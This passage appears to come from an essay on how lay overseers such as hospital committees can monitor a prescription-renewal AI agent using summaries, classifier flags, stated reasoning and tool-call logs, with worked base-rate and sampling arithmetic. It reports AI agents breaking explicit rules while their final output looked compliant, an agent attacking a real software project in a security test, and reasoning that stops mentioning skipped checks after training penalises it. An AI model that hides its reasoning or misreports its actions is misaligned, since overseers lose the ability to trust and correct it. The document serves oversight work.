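A summarising model may also fail to summarise the passage an overseer most needs. In July 2026, an agent in one of AISI's security tests tried to attack a real software project. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model summarising the agent's reasoning appears to have refused to process one passage because of its content. That refusal was visible in the text, but software that skipped failed summaries and counted the rest would have hidden it, so refusals need their own line on the dashboard.

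Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in the agent's research paper in public databases and could not confirm 18 of 46. For a paper that people had written on the same problem, they could not confirm 4 of 69. A reference missing from the databases isn't necessarily invented, but someone would have to check each one by hand to rule that out.

Small error rates also add up over a long report. If 2% of the statements in machine-written summaries have no basis in the log, and the errors are independent, a monthly report with 50 statements has a 64% chance of containing at least one such statement.

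Researchers sometimes have another model grade the summaries, which is fast but can miss omissions that the summaries share. In part of the *Insights Generator* (2026) evaluation, a model pools the findings of several summarising systems and scores each system's report against the pool. If every system missed an event, it isn't in the pool, and no system loses marks for it. The same model compares reports in pairs and picks the one an engineer would find more useful for fixing the agent. An engineer may find a report useful even if it omits a harm that patients would care about.

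### Rare events and false flags

A label that is right 95% of the time sounds good enough for a dashboard. Suppose a model searches 100,000 conversations for cases in which the agent renewed a drug after the patient had described a serious allergic reaction to it. This happens in 1 conversation in 1,000. The model catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Event happened | Event did not happen | Total |
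|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

About 98% of the flags are false. The dashboard would show the event in 5.1% of conversations, about 50 times the true rate of 0.1%. The model would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations for even half of its flags to be right.

In principle, an analyst can correct the count:

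true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the figures above, that gives (5.09% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the analyst assumes a false-flag rate of 5% and the real rate is 4.9%, the estimate will be off by as much as the event rate, and few hospitals will know the false-flag rate that precisely.

Running the labels a second time and requiring two flags could leave most of the false flags in place, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. Even if the second pass made its mistakes independently, about 90 real cases and 250 false ones would remain, so only roughly a quarter of the flags would be right.

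Having people read a random sample of the flags works better. If physicians read 300 of the 5,090 flags and confirm 6, the estimated number of real cases among all the flags is about 100, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 220. This estimate is imprecise but far closer to the truth than 5,090. The dashboard should show the confirmed cases and the estimate, and show the raw number of flags only to the people who plan the reading.

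False flags in real use also tend to cluster by topic, so they can be mistaken for a meaningful pattern. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety filters, they found that the filters wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, questions about computer security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A chart of flags by topic would have made Dungeons & Dragons players look like a risk group.

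The filters also missed conversations, flagging only 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes and 60% in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels. One weakness of these comparisons is that Tamkin and colleagues treated another model's ratings as the truth.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning appeals to lay readers because it seems to explain in ordinary language why the agent acted, and it often helps. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report for that model calls monitoring written reasoning one of the company's most effective techniques. But the model learned to produce this text in training, and training can change what it writes without changing what it does.

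Suppose the prescription agent skips a required check of kidney test results in 100 renewals every month. In April, its supplier retrains it with a penalty for reasoning that mentions a skipped check, and the agent learns to mention fewer of them. Its reasoning mentions 90 of the skipped checks in March and 45 in June. A chart based on the reasoning would show that skipped checks had halved, while one based on tool calls would show 100 in both months, because the log has no request to the laboratory database for any of those renewals.

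According to Google's safety report, the company also avoids training its models directly against its monitors, so that the models' reasoning stays informative. A regulator with no technical background can ask any supplier whether it follows the same rule and whether it has ever broken the rule by accident.

Models can also do more of their work without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on mathematics problems without written working and solved ones that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty. Mathematics problems need no outside information, but a prescription agent has to query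 a database to learn a patient's potassium level, so it leaves a record of the query even if it writes nothing about its reasons. Still, an overseer can't assume that a decision was simple because its explanation is short or tidy.

The displayed reasoning is sometimes a summary. Willison notes that Anthropic used a smaller model to summarise the longer passages of reasoning from two Claude models released in 2025. A committee that receives such text may mistake it for the original reasoning.

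Stated reasoning can still be useful. If an agent writes "the patient reported an allergic reaction, but I will renew anyway", an overseer has good reason to investigate. Silence or a reassuring explanation is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says it treats reasoning transcripts with caution when investigating misbehaviour, and also considers which alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

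### What a lay overseer can check

Comparing the agent's statements with its recorded actions requires patience but no statistics. Three invented extracts show what a patient advocate might find:

| Stated by the agent | Recorded in the log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Kidney test is recent, so renewal is safe" | No request to the laboratory database | The log contains no basis for the statement |
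| "The pharmacy record confirms 10 mg" | The pharmacy record returned 20 mg | The statement is false |
| No reason given | The agent found a drug interaction and escalated | The action was sensible without an explanation |

The agent's final message also needs to be checked against the log. *is gemini 3 scheming in the wild* examined an agent, taken from an official tutorial, that broke an explicit rule in 80% of runs with Google's Gemini 3 and in 65% to 100% of runs with other models. The agent's output looked compliant, and the violation appeared only in the log of its steps.

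Such comparisons depend on what the software stores. Pilditch and colleagues could not follow every exchange between sub-agents from their log, and suggested recording what each file contained when an agent read it. For the prescription agent, that means storing the pharmacy's answer as well as the request, because the pharmacy may correct its record later.

As a second check, a committee member can pick 20 statements from a summary at random, open the linked passages and see whether each one supports its statement. If all 20 are supported, as many as 14% of the summary's statements could still be unsupported. If the member checks 60 and all are supported, that limit drops to about 5%. Members may stop opening the links after a few good months, much as physicians can gradually start endorsing renewals they haven't read, so the minutes should record how many passages they opened.

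Overseers can find what a summary left out by checking it against random excerpts from the log. Links in the summary don't help with this, because they lead only to passages it used. Utah's agreement with Doctronic already requires the company to supply some random excerpts. The excerpts should come from the whole log, and someone other than the supplier should draw them. Overseers should write down what they consider important in each excerpt before they read the machine's summary of it, then compare the two. Twenty excerpts a month, at five minutes each, would take less than two hours.

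Reading random excerpts is a good way to find common faults but not rare ones. If the summarising model misses side effects in one conversation out of ten, a random sample of 20 excerpts has an 88% chance of including at least one such conversation. For an event that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the chance is 2%. A committee looking for rare harms should therefore also review flagged cases and conversations with patients who later complained or went to hospital, whether or not the model flagged those conversations.
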